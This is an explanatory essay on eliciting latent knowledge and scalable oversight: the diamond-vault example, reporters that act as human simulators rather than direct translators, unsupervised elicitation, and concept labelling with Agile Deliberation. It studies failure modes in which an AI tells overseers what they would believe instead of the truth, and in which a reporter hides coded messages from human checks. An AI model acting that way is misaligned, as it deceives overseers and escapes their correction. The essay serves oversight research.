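*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that runs a vault to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People approve the sequences whose predicted video looks good. But in some of those videos, the diamond is visible only because a thief has tampered with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some way, or it couldn't have predicted the false picture.

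To get at this knowledge, the developers add another head, called the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases that people have labelled. Two rules could fit those labels:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

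| Case | Is the diamond there? | Overseer's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator | Rule the answer favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Theft in full view | No | No | No | No | Neither |
| Theft behind a false picture | No | Yes | No | Yes | Simulator |
| Glare hides the diamond | Yes | No | Yes | No | Simulator |

If both rules work perfectly, they differ only where the overseer is wrong. Every disambiguating example therefore favours the simulator.

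Asking more questions makes this worse. If the overseer makes a predictable mistake on 2% of cases, a random sample of 100 labels has an 87% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 200 has a 98% chance. One mistake is enough to put the simulator ahead. A system that picks the examples on which its heads disagree, as DivDis does, would select the cases the overseer gets wrong. If other people make the same mistakes, a majority vote has the problem described earlier for questions that most people get wrong.

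Only predictable mistakes have this effect. A slip of the finger counts against both rules, because the simulator can't foresee it either.

Keeping the head that the overseer's answers contradict would work if the system knew that the other head was a simulator. But if the heads are a bird rule and a water rule, the one that a competent birdwatcher contradicts is the wrong one. Stating the intention in words doesn't identify the right head either. An overseer can say, "I mean whether the diamond is there, not whether it looks that way," but the system still has to find the head that tracks whether the diamond is there, and both heads give the same answers wherever the overseer is right.

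An overseer who makes no mistakes during training gives the system no evidence for either rule. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of both claims in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if the AI considers it the most probable one, and they reward the AI for matching the evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every AI that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances is a simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, the process may still produce a simulator, provided nothing in it favors one AI over another that does equally well in training.

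One example is an AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. The engineer may label every training example correctly and still miss a subtle flaw in later code. The AI might report the flaw, or it might predict that the engineer would call the code correct.

The second result is only that a simulator may emerge, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the AI or favour one type of rule over another. Christiano and colleagues also say it isn't obvious which rule ordinary training would find. They want a method that works however the AI reasons, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure. Both works are theoretical and include no tests of overseers.

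### Ways around the overseer's mistakes

The most direct remedy is to find out the truth by other means. In medicine, a laboratory can examine tissue from a skin lesion. Doctors had confirmed the diagnosis this way for 13,072 of the 20,260 images that DeGrave and colleagues recoloured. In one case, a program and the team's dermatologists both found a lesion suspicious, but it turned out to be benign. Labelling that lesion "benign" gives the model evidence against the rule "whatever a dermatologist would say".

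Christiano and colleagues suggest something similar for the vault. A person operates it, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what happened. If the operator exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software and the observers happen to think of three others, the operator's label will be right when the observers' labels would be wrong. But the AI could learn to simulate a more careful person, who checks all hundred weaknesses. Simulating this person would match every label but still fail if the AI used a physical effect that no human knows about.

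Another option is to improve the overseer's understanding with help from other AI systems. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and competent, but object that training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less compute than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. The overseer's understanding could therefore lag behind the AI's. They also consider having people adopt the best predictive model a computer can find, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond".

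The overseer might not need to understand every case. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a condition under which judgements about the cases the overseer does understand are enough. Suppose the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of two features. If the overseer can judge an outcome that has only the first feature and another that has only the second, the system can work out both weights and apply them to harder cases. If the features always occur together in equal amounts, the system can learn only the sum of the weights, just as it can't separate birds from water using only matching photographs. The same weighted sum must also hold for the harder cases, and the overseer can't check that directly.

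*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model on feedback labeled by quality, then asking it for the answers an ideal evaluator would approve. An ideal evaluator's feedback would be better than any seen in training, so the model may be able to extend the pattern in more than one way.

Some methods use no human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) instead searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On a task where models outperform people, this method reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels. The researchers estimated human accuracy at 60%, based on labels from five annotators. Those annotators were perfectly consistent, so asking them again would not have revealed their errors.

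But a consistent set of labels may be about something other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods, along with methods that train a model on easy questions so that it will answer hard ones well. In one test, a model had to tell correct solutions to maths problems from incorrect ones. Adding a remark that a character agreed with one randomly chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. In another test, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method sorted them by political leaning.

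Some results were better. A method trained only on easy questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, distinguished safe computer commands from malicious ones with an AUC of 0.87, but only with the larger of two models. No method did well on all the tests. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures in real use could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to compare with.

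Since better feedback may not be enough, developers could also make the simulator harder to learn by penalising complexity during training, because a simulator has to contain a model of a person. Christiano and colleagues reply that a translator could be even more complex if the predictor represents the world in an unfamiliar way, perhaps in terms of atoms. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals for solving the problem, 32 of which won prizes. One popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help another AI with a task. But when people can't check an answer, the reporter could use it to pass information in a code that the other AI would learn to read.

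### When the overseer hasn't decided

All these remedies assume a right answer exists. But whether a tuna sandwich counts as "gourmet tuna" depends on whom you ask, and that person may never have thought about it.

In *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023), 14 volunteers each built an image classifier for one concept. They received the concept's name and a short description, which they could interpret freely. The volunteer assigned "stop sign" decided to count only real signs in traffic, not drawings, stickers or posters. Volunteers described their concept in a few phrases, labelled 100 images, and then labelled five more batches of 100 that the system chose by uncertainty sampling. The whole process took about 24 minutes on average.

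The researchers also hired online workers to label images using the volunteers' written instructions. For the seven hardest concepts, 600 labels from the volunteer produced a better classifier than 3,000 from the workers. Each volunteer had also labelled the test images, so the workers had to match that person's view, which is the right standard when the aim is to learn what that person means. The instructions evidently left out part of what the volunteers meant.

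*Agile Modeling* treats each label as correct. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Deliberation*, starts from the observation that people often have only a vague idea at first. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model divides the concept into smaller ones. For "healthy food", these might include fresh fruit, which probably counts, and fried fast food, which probably doesn't. The person decides which to include or exclude.
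2. The system finds borderline images that raise a single issue, such as salads with creamy dressing.
3. The person labels them and can explain any disagreement with the model.
4. The system drafts several new definitions and keeps the one that best fits all the labels so far. The person can edit it.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. The definition also serves as the instructions for the classifier, a vision-language model that takes both images and text.

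Nine people with no professional experience of content moderation each took part in two 90-minute sessions. In one they used this system, and in the other they searched for borderline images and revised the definition by hand. The concepts were "healthy food" and "paid to play", meaning clickbait that promises unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. After about 45 minutes of work, each person labelled 200 new images. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores against those labels.

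| Concept and method | Model with only the short description | Model that expands the description itself | Model with the person's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

People's definitions helped in three of the four rows, but each row represents only a few people and the scores varied widely. All the participants preferred Agile Deliberation and said it took less effort. One person who worked by hand said, "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions."

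The first column shows how differently people understood the same words. Both "healthy food" groups started from the same description and model, yet the model scored 0.48 with the first group and 0.82 with the second. The difference probably comes from the participants' labels. In the first group, only about a third of the images the model classified as healthy met the participants' own standards.

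### Is a changed answer an error or a discovery?

A person may start to answer differently after looking at borderline images. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes the same problem in evaluation, where people's criteria shift while they grade. The calculations for noisy answers assume a fixed intention, so they would treat the change as an error.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) explains in more detail why labels vary. It distinguishes between ambiguity in the items, an annotator's consistent tendencies, and factors within a person that change from moment to moment. It also allows the true label to differ between people when the task is subjective. A change of mind is hard to classify this way, because the same person now has a different true label.

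A system could look for evidence of what happened by showing earlier examples again. Suppose someone labels three salads with creamy dressing "healthy", labels a fourth "unhealthy", and then sees the first three again. If they now label all three "unhealthy" and mention the dressing, they have probably made a decision about dressing. If they still label them "healthy", the fourth label may be a slip, or that salad may differ in some other way, such as its size. The test isn't perfect, because someone who has just given a reason may change the other labels only to be consistent.

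The distinction affects what the system learns. Agile Deliberation scores each new definition against every label so far. In the salad example, a definition that allows creamy dressing matches three of the four labels, and one that excludes it matches only one. If the person has changed their mind, the system will favour the definition they have just rejected, unless they edit it by hand or correct the old labels. Giving recent labels more weight would help in that case, but it would make the error worse if the latest label was a slip.

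Questions can also influence what people decide. Someone who sees many creamy salads may settle on a rule about dressing, but might have chosen one about portion size after seeing large plates. Wang and colleagues couldn't test this because they never had anyone define the same concept twice. They reasoned that participants would bring their first definition to the second session.

### Models that answer for the overseer

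A vision-language model could answer the system's questions in place of a person. The automatic classifiers in the table above, which used versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, directly measure how well this works. For participants whose idea of healthy food was close to the model's, the short description was enough, and further work slightly lowered the score. For the others, the model's expansion of the description raised F1 by 0.02 to 0.05, and a definition the person developed raised it by 0.08 to 0.11. Newer models would probably recognise the images better, but their answers about which foods each person considers healthy would still be guesses.

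Models are more useful when the overseer lacks knowledge. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians* combined 83 studies, mostly of older models. It found no significant difference in accuracy between the models and non-expert physicians, but the models were 15.8 percentage points less accurate than experts. In June 2026, HealthDay's *Performance of AI Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* described a comparison of AI with 652 physicians on 1,117 skin cases. According to ReachMD's *Limits of AI for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Real-World Settings* (2026), a modern model outperformed physicians with less than three years' experience and matched those with three to ten. Dermatologists with more than ten years' experience did better than every model. An overseer with little training could therefore get better labels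 from a model, but these studies tested diagnosis, not whether a classifier should use a feature such as brown spots.

Using a model doesn't remove the human simulator problem. If the model learned from people's judgements, it may give the answer people would give, even when they would be wrong. The developers then have to find out whether the model itself is a translator or a simulator.

A model also can't decide what a person wants. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* illustrates this with a made-up preference for poems about the sun. In its dataset, any poem containing the word "sun" was the better one, but the model was asked only which poem was better. The paper's method failed, as intended, because nothing in the question revealed the preference.
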